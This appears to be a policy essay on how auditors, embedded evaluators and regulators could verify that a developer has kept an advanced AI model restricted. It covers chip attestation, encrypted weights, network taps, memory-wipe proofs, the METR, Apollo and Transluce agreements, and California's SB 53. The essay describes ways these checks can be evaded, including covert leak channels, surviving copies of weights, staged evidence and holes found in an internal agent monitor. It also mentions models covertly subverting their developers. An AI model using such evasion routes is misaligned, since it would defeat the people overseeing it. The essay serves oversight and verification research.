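Developers object that the accounts would reveal too much. A full record of a company's training runs would show a competitor what the company is working on and how efficiently it uses its chips.

Baker and colleagues reply that the verifier could check declarations on secured computers that release only a little information, such as whether the developer passed. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) likewise argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without making companies or states reveal their secrets. One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe includes a data centre that can run private computations and has been verified by both sides. Nobody has built such a data centre yet. A company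 and its auditor might manage without it by signing a confidentiality agreement and doing the work on the company's premises, but two rival governments could not.

Efficiency gains are a harder problem. If the developer secretly finds a way to answer customers with 10% less computing, its declared work will seem to fill chip hours that are actually free. Baker and colleagues reply that a new method may also change the chips' power pattern, so a verifier who monitors both the declared work and the power pattern could notice. That is plausible for a major redesign, but Kimpson's results don't show whether it would hold for a small improvement to inference software.

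The same 1,000 unexplained chips also become more useful over several years. If a later model needed only a tenth as many FLOP per token, they could run 100,000 agents instead of 10,000. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot keep a given level of ability out of reach forever, but they think it can give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

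Baker and colleagues think a verifier might be able to account for smaller deployments more completely by using security features built into the chips or by intercepting the data that passes between them. Either method might let her confirm that a model's weights had stayed on approved chips and that she knew about every use, without having to infer this from electricity consumption.

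## Can hardware report what it has run?

Some chips can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, of which software they have loaded. The signature comes from a secret key inside the chip, so the company that owns the machine cannot easily forge it. An auditor who trusts the chip could therefore use attestations to check a developer's claims about its servers, instead of inferring what the servers run from their electricity use.

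### How attestation works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a server is running the program that the developer claims. The usual procedure, which Shiina and colleagues rely on in CORDE, has four parts:

1. **Key.** The manufacturer builds a signing key into the chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. **Measurement.** When the protected software starts, the system hashes it along with its settings. These hashes are called *measurements*.
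3. **Report.** The auditor sends the server a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurements. As Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains, the number shows that the report is fresh, so the developer cannot replay an old one.
4. **Check.** The auditor verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. She then compares the measurements with those of a program she has already reviewed.

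A valid attestation report shows what the server loaded at the start, but not what it has done since. To find out which models ran, a verifier would need the approved program to hash each set of weights before using it and keep a log. The attestation would show only that the program was genuine, so the verifier's trust in the log would depend heavily on reviewing the program's code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation confirms that the intended software is running, but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors.

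Attestation usually comes with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer. The hardware stops the operating system, other programs and even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. Using such environments to protect data during processing is called *confidential computing*.

Intel and AMD processors have had these environments for years. AI chips gained them more recently, notably with NVIDIA's H100. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that, as of April 2025, the protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips. It therefore could not have covered a model like X, which needs 16 chips. NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would remove this limit. It now advertises protected training and inference on its chips, with encrypted links between components, and Apple uses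 NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips this way.

Google announced its first AI system of this kind, the TPU 8tx, in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the system checks the identity and security settings of each AI chip before giving it access to protected memory. Some customers will be able to install it in their own data centres, but key security details remain unpublished.

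The technology still has ordinary bugs. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known fault in which a chip's measurements fail to match, and advises users to stop the machine completely and start it again. An auditor would need a way to tell such faults from cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that protected environments on AI chips needed more research and development before regulators could depend on them.

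### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's device. The service launched in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips. According to Converge Digest, every server presents an attestation to the user's device, which can compare the attested measurements with a public log of Apple's software. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

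In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it has to rely on other companies' hardware. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against a bad supplier. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every piece of Google hardware in the service. It also requires attestation for parts that could leak users' data if compromised to rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not fake a report alone.

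InfoQ (2026) described the extension as a preview that would grow over the summer. Apple (2025) published an auditor's report on its controls over the system that provisions the servers, but the report covers the year to July 2025, before the move to Google.

Private Cloud Compute is meant to assure users that Apple cannot read their requests, and a user's device can refuse to send anything to a server that fails the attestation check. But someone secretly running model X would have no reason to ask for an attestation. To restrict X with this technology, a developer would have to make the weights unusable without an attestation.

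### Locking the weights

The developer can do this by storing the weights in encrypted form and controlling who gets the key:

1. The developer encrypts the weights of X and gives the key to a separate key service.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on which programs and machines may run X.
3. A machine that needs X sends an attestation to the key service.
4. If the report matches the agreed list, the service sends the key over an encrypted channel that only the protected environment can read. It also records the release.

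Shiina and colleagues built a small version of this, called CORDE, to protect users' saved conversations. The service that holds the key gives it only to a program with the expected measurements. Petrie and colleagues call the equivalent for AI models "controlled deployment" and suggest using it so that other countries can run a model but not extract it.

For model X, the record of releases would list every machine that had been able to run the locked copy. An intruder who stole the encrypted file could not use it. The approved program could also accept requests only from the 40 customer organisations and the internal team, and log the requests it accepted.

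The same method could distinguish Fable from Mythos, which a proof about weights alone cannot do. The program approved for Fable would include the safety classifiers, so a version without them would have different measurements and would not receive the key.

If the developer can add programs to the approved list by itself, it can add one that gives its executives unrestricted access to X. The auditor should at least see every change to the list, and preferably have to approve it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states could control its rules.

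### What the lock leaves open

Encrypting a model does not protect against the use of copies made earlier. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and researchers load them onto other machines for testing. If one unencrypted copy survives, it will run on any suitable hardware without a key or an attestation. Chips outside the scheme could therefore still run the model, and finding them requires compute accounting or a search for hidden data centres.

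The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained its signing keys could produce valid reports for machines that have no protections. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

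Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated protections of this kind. This is especially a problem when checking that a model has been withheld, because the developer under inspection often controls the building that houses the machines.

Manufacturers nevertheless present confidential computing as a defence against insiders. NVIDIA says that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, made the more modest argument that it lowers the risk of data centre operators accessing sensitive data. Apple, which uses the technology as a customer, says it does not rely on it alone to stop attacks by people with privileged access.

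In an audit of a cooperative company, attestation would still be a useful check on mistakes and on employees who break the rules. It is much weaker evidence when the developer is willing to tamper with its own servers.

### Sealed devices or added equipment

Two proposals try to deal with an owner who cheats. Petrie and colleagues would put AI chips inside tamper-resistant devices, which they call Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEGs. Cankaya would leave the chips as they are and watch the data entering and leaving them.

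| | FlexHEGs | Added equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | A sealed enclosure and an extra processor for each AI chip or group of chips | Taps on network cables and a few isolated computers for checking samples |
| What both sides must trust | The design, the supply chain and the seal | Simple optical parts and physical security; each side uses its own computers |
| Cost | New hardware around the AI chips | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
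| Readiness | Needs substantial research | A draft design, with early pilots of some parts |

In a flexHEG, the enclosure holds the AI chip and all its memory. A *guarantee processor* sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out. It can also encrypt data leaving the device and sign statements about the chip's work. Several devices can combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

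If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the device's secrets, including its signing key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

FlexHEGs could deal with earlier copies if the developer used them from the start of training. The guarantee processors could require every version of X to be encrypted before it leaves the devices, so that only other approved devices could read it and no ordinary server would ever hold a usable copy. This would not help with models that already exist, or with a developer that trained X on ordinary chips.

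The devices could also enforce rules. For example, a guarantee processor might block its chip unless the owner installed an update every three months. That would keep security up to date but give whoever controlled the updates power over other people's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through such systems.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain to be monitored in a way that all parties accept. They are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to compromise on security. Cankaya is much more sceptical that two rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a saboteur in a factory can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also thinks that no seal is likely to stop a highly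 capable state in the near future, so guards, cameras or other sensors would still have to monitor the machines.

### Checking the traffic

Cankaya's system starts from the kind of network tap described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would work like this:

1. Taps hash all the data entering and leaving a group of servers. The auditor receives only the hashes.
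2. The developer keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a list of which data belonged to which job.
3. The auditor later picks some hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own building, which contains at least three sets of computers. The developer trusts one set, the auditor another and a third party the last.
4. Each set re-runs the job and checks that the model was on the approved list. The room releases a result only if all three agree.

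If the developer cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the cause might be a false declaration or a technical fault. They would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Otherwise, a developer that cheated could blame every discrepancy on a technical fault, or a harmless fault could end the agreement.

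The auditor's equipment could also be used to spy on the developer, so the developer has to see everything it sends out. Optical splitters allow this by sending the same light signal to both parties. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together. It has no software to hack, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The developer's equipment then retransmits the signal at altered times to remove any message hidden in the timing.

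Cankaya also thinks the computers could reproduce the original answers exactly, despite the rounding differences that complicate ordinary re-running. The developer would have to record how many requests each chip processed together, and details such as the chip type and software version. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters. The method has to imitate the original chip's arithmetic in software, and the demonstration version is not yet efficient.

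This design is better than a power meter for checking a claim about model X, because re-running can expose a switch between X and Y. The taps would also record employees' use of the servers, so the auditor could check internal deployment as well as customers' requests.

A hidden job could still run inside the group of servers, but it would be of little use until its results got out. The developer might try to send them past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more practical to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. One kilobit per second carries about 31 tokens per second, at four bytes per token. That is far too slow for the output of 10,000 secret AI agents, but fast enough for one person to converse with X all day.

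The cost target is still an aspiration. If the developer's 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, 1% of that would be $30 million and 10% would be $300 million. Even $30 million is several times what the most demanding proposed audits would cost in a year, though the equipment should last more than a year.

Practical work has begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with *DiFR*'s method of re-running requests on one rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. But Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built one important part, a tamper-resistant device that uses fixed circuits to strip hidden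 signals from network traffic.

Baker and colleagues expected that, without substantial further progress, people could get around both built-in and added hardware. A simpler version of the added equipment may be good enough sooner for a single company and its auditor, because neither has to defend against an intelligence agency working for the other. This equipment would cover only servers whose cables the auditor had tapped.

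### Proving that a model is gone

None of these systems can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The developer can show an auditor an empty disk, but the auditor cannot know whether another disk holds a copy. To be sure, she would have to examine every storage device in the world at the same moment.

If every copy of X is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all useless, so the auditor only has to establish that no copy of the key survives. But the key is a tiny file that is far easier to copy than the weights, so she can plausibly establish this only if the key never left hardware she trusts.

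The auditor can get much better evidence about a particular machine through a *proof of secure erasure*, which Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains. She makes the machine fill its memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for the numbers at unpredictable locations. If the machine returns the right numbers quickly enough, it must have stored them, so there was no room for anything else.

Without the time limit, a cheating developer could keep the weights in memory and calculate each number only when the auditor asked for it. Amodo Design's method makes each number depend on a long chain of earlier ones. The test assumed the machine had one millisecond to reply, in which its main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. Recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536.

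Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a server unit with some of the leading AI chips, would take about 43 minutes. Disks take far longer to wipe. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours, though wiping several drives in parallel might shorten this.

Some memory has to stay unwiped, because the machine needs a basic operating system and drivers to run the test. Amodo Design thinks this remainder should be under one gigabyte. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so it would not fit in one machine's unwiped memory, but a developer could in principle split it across about 500 machines. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

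The auditor also has to wipe all connected machines at once, or the developer could move the weights to a machine she wasn't wiping. A successful test would then show that those machines held almost nothing else at that moment, but not whether somebody had copied X to a different building the week before.

The test is more useful at the start of monitoring than as proof of deletion. If the auditor wipes a group of servers just after fitting the network taps, she knows no complete copy of X remains on them. The taps will then record a hash of any weights the developer loads over the network.

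## What can evaluators working inside a developer confirm?

Network taps and sealed chips cover only the machines they are installed on. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside the developer, can ask whether there are other machines, read unpublished records and talk to the people who run the models. This arrangement went from public pledges to signed contracts in about two months in autumn 2026.

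### From pledges to contracts

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff might have been using it for a long time. Apollo, a laboratory that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Testers cannot learn that by sending questions to the model.

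*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called on AI companies to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as part of the answer. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, already published hundreds of pages about its models. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlighted his admission of the completeness problem: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

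Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Anthropic describes it, commits companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a looser promise than Altman's.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

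OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each would do:

- **Apollo Research** would assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own tests had missed.
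- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, would review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** would analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments is to check who has used a model. Apollo's comes closest, because one of the claims Apollo set out to test is about use inside the company.

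### What the contracts allow

Apollo Research had published its own plan, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), six weeks earlier. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. OpenAI's announcement used nearly the same four claims.

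The third is a negative claim, like those about withheld models. To confirm it, Apollo would need a complete record of internal use, or at least good reason to think the missing parts were harmless.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of an agreement. The table compares the agreement's terms with Apollo's and those of METR's assessment at Anthropic, which began before the September pledges.

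| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and staff | Data on models, training and staffing; about 15 interviews; no hands-on use of unreleased models | First stage: selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, and researchers to explain them | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and many past transcripts |
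| Duration | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who sets the questions | METR controlled its methods; Anthropic could refuse individual requests | Four agreed claims, but the two sides dispute the scope | The agreed subject is OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
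| Right to discuss redactions | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The most important entry for a withheld model is Transluce's restriction on internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one but cannot publish results about it. If it found that OpenAI's staff were using that model in a way the company had denied, its public report would probably have to leave this out. However, the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management would know.

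Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and calls the pilot a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what Transluce was not allowed to examine.

At OpenAI, METR has more freedom than this within the chosen training run and the agreed access. It sets its own priorities and can change its searches as it learns more. But the agreement fixes the run, so METR could investigate it very well and still learn nothing about a different model.

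### What employees say

Apollo accepted an unusual condition that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. (An attestation here is a statement by the company, unlike the signed reports that chips produce.) If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

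Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that another team has been running a model OpenAI says it shelved. Apollo could publish this finding, subject to redactions, if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found the usage records. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to make a statement.

The rule has a reasonable basis, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours about other teams, and an evaluator should not publish a serious accusation based on one conversation. A formal statement also commits the company, so OpenAI could not blame a confused engineer if the statement later proved false.

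But conversations are most valuable when the records are incomplete, and the rule prevents Apollo from publishing statements that it cannot match to a record. Apollo can still use these statements as leads. An evaluator who hears about the shelved model can request the relevant team's records if her agreed access covers them. Employees also have to be willing to talk, and some may be cautious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that one of them linked to communications with METR.

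### A public claim tested against private evidence

METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October is the best test so far of what an evaluator can learn by comparing a company's public statements with its private records. It concerned the pace of AI research, not whether Anthropic had withheld a model.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, so it could judge what the public would miss. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

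In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

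The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. A developer could similarly say of a restricted model, "We have no evidence of access outside our partner group." That might be accurate even while the security team's notes list an unexplained login. An evaluator who reads both the statement and the notes can catch such omissions, which are probably more common than outright lies.

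METR also estimated a speed-up of about twofold. On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Even with eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not measure the speed-up precisely, but it could tell that the public wording was too confident.

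METR worked from records and interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR had not asked to try those models. This was reasonable for a study of research speed, but someone checking a claim about a withheld model would want to run the model, if only to confirm that the records and the company's claim refer to the same one.

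Anthropic also withdrew a planned check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to check how the company divided its computing between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. This was probably the part of the plan closest to compute accounting. It might have shown how good Anthropic's records of its own computing are, though it would not have exposed a small hidden job.

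### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. The withheld items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

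This last point makes the redactions more costly, because another expert might interpret the same data differently but cannot see it.

Evidence about who used a model should lose less when redacted. An evaluator could report that she compared every account with the approved list and found three that were not on it, without naming a customer or revealing how the company trains its models. Another evaluator could repeat the comparison and should get the same result. The details of an intrusion might have to stay secret until the company had fixed the weakness, but a contract could set a deadline for disclosing them.

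### The argument over publication

The redaction terms followed weeks of negotiation. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

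The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The worry is realistic, because a few organisations do most of this work and METR now has agreements with both companies. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The restriction on working at two laboratories seems fairly harmless if the evaluating organisation has enough staff. Having employees watch could do real damage, since an employee is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a secret use of a model while a colleague is listening.

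Another source told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's case for secrecy is stronger than a purely commercial one, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could accelerate the race it wants to slow. But a company can use the same argument to hide an embarrassing fact, and outsiders cannot tell when it is doing so.

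As a compromise, METR controlled its conclusions and Anthropic controlled the published evidence. Apollo's agreement does not allow redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, although a company can usually find another reason to redact. The right to say that a redaction affected the conclusions is probably more useful, because the evaluator can use it without first proving the company's motive.

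Independence also depends on money and careers. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work. Embedded evaluators and developers have mostly written their own rules on such conflicts, whereas financial auditors face binding ones.

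### Apollo's complaint

The most public dispute so far began in early December, less than a month after OpenAI announced the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

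The November announcement gives some support to Chen's word "initial", because it divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first. OpenAI could therefore start with a narrow scope without breaking that commitment. But the announcement also said that Apollo would assess whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, and nobody can assess that from one part of one model's training. If Meinke is right about the *full* scope, the assessment no longer covers the claim about internal use.

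Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess the agreed claims. The group added that the announcement itself had fallen short of Altman's promise in September. Mowshowitz had also compared the announcement with that promise before the dispute, noting that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, answered that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

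EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

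The public can follow this argument only because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". That right lets an evaluator complain, but it does not make any records available. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the scope it has in mind for the second stage. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

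### Checking a 14-day wait

Anthropic has since created an internal restriction that an embedded evaluator could check. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Customers would see no sign of a violation, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

METR has already used some of the necessary evidence. Brinsa explains that METR's autumn assessment recorded the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models that Anthropic never released. If most employees, including the research teams, could freely use a model for their work on day five, Anthropic would have a lot to explain.

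A later date would prove much less. A small research group might have had the model from the first day, and the people who trained it certainly ran it, because they had to test it. The evaluator would therefore need records of each early use and a rule for classifying them. The rule should presumably allow running the model to look for dangerous behaviour, but not asking it to fix the code that will train its successor. Much depends on how the rule treats cases in between, such as a safety test whose results also help researchers improve the next model.

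She would also need to know when the 14 days begin. Training has several stages, and a developer could save a usable version weeks before it declares the model finished. Research done with that version might comply with the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose.

### What this would settle about model X

Suppose a developer says model X is open only to 40 organisations and one internal team, and it lets six evaluators work in its offices for four months, read logs and source code, and talk to anyone in private. They would have better access than either Apollo or Transluce has at OpenAI.

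Evaluators could learn most about **internal use**. An evaluator with an ordinary staff account can try to open X and see whether the system refuses. She can read the list of people allowed to use it, search the company's code for programs that call it, and ask other teams which models they use. Widespread use would be hard to hide from her because so many people would know about it.

Use by only a few people is harder to detect. Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 employees use X without permission. If she interviews 15 employees at random, about as many people as METR interviewed, and they answer honestly, she has only a 26% chance of finding one of the 20. With 150 interviews, the chance rises to about 95%. She should therefore choose the interviewees herself and pick people who are likely to know, such as the engineers who manage the computing clusters.

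The company's monitoring records would help, but they may have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Before relying on such a monitor to show that no agent had used X, an evaluator would need to test it.

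The evaluators could also largely determine whether **other products** use X. They could read the code that decides which model answers each request and follow changes to it for four months. If a chatbot were sending its hardest questions to X, the engineers responsible would know, and the evaluators could confirm it by re-running some of those questions.

Evaluators inside a developer can check for access by outside users more thoroughly than an ordinary log audit can, mainly because they can investigate anything odd. They can ask why a contractor's account has access, or read the internal report on a suspicious login. But they only have access within the company, and cloud providers or contractors may hold some of the records.

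Without compute records, the evaluators could not rule out a copy of X running on **undeclared machines**. A few people could run one on 16 chips without using the company's normal tools. To look for it, they would need invoices for every chip the company bought or rented, a list of the jobs that ran on each cluster, and enough power or usage data to check that list. METR saw figures for training compute at Anthropic, which would not reveal a job of this size. Even complete records would probably leave a margin of error large enough to hide it.

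Evaluators could still learn something important from invoices without measuring any electricity. For example, invoices might reveal that the developer is paying for a data centre that evaluators have not been shown. Invoices are more useful evidence than interviews, so an offer of unlimited interviews does not make up for a refusal to show invoices.

To find out whether anyone had copied the weights, the evaluators could check who had opened the files containing them and whether the security team had investigated a theft, but they could not see a copy that somebody had already taken elsewhere.

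All of this assumes the developer is not staging what the evaluators see. After its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Longer stays make deception harder because more employees have to maintain it for longer. But a developer that knows when the evaluators will leave can wait until then to break its restrictions on the model.

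## What can regulators demand to see?

Embedded evaluators see only what their agreement with the developer allows, and the developer can refuse to sign one. A government can make disclosure compulsory and punish false answers. But American state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to submit reports, and give officials no new power to inspect the systems the reports describe.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the authority gets | Can it test a claim that a model has not been deployed? |
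|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Not under the act itself, though the Attorney General can issue subpoenas |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Similar summaries and reports, plus a company registration | Not under the act itself, though a state office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | A yearly report by an independent auditor | Only through the auditor |
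| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models apply from August 2026 | Any information needed to assess compliance | Yes for a model on the EU market; disputed for one used only internally |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer that withholds a model has therefore not deployed it and doesn't have to publish a report about it.

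A restricted model counts as deployed once the first outside customer can use it. The developer must then publish a report on the model, including summaries of its risk assessments and any general restrictions on use. Access for third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. The exception makes sense for a safety tester such as METR, but a company might try to describe a trial by its preferred customers as an evaluation.

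The act does apply to internal use. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

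These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Officials could learn from them that a withheld model exists and that employees use it. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the act doesn't require it to list its internal models, their users or the computing power they use. The act also gives the office no right to enter a data centre, read access logs or query a model. If a developer left model X out of its summary, the office could not use SB 53 to search for X and would have to rely on a tip, for example from an employee protected by the act's whistleblower rules.

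Derivative models can also fall outside the act. The 10²⁶ threshold counts the original training and later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned copy of X would still be covered. But a smaller model trained from scratch on X's answers might not be, because the definition does not mention the computing used to train X.

### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Only the first rule applies to smaller developers, and the act sets no penalty for them.

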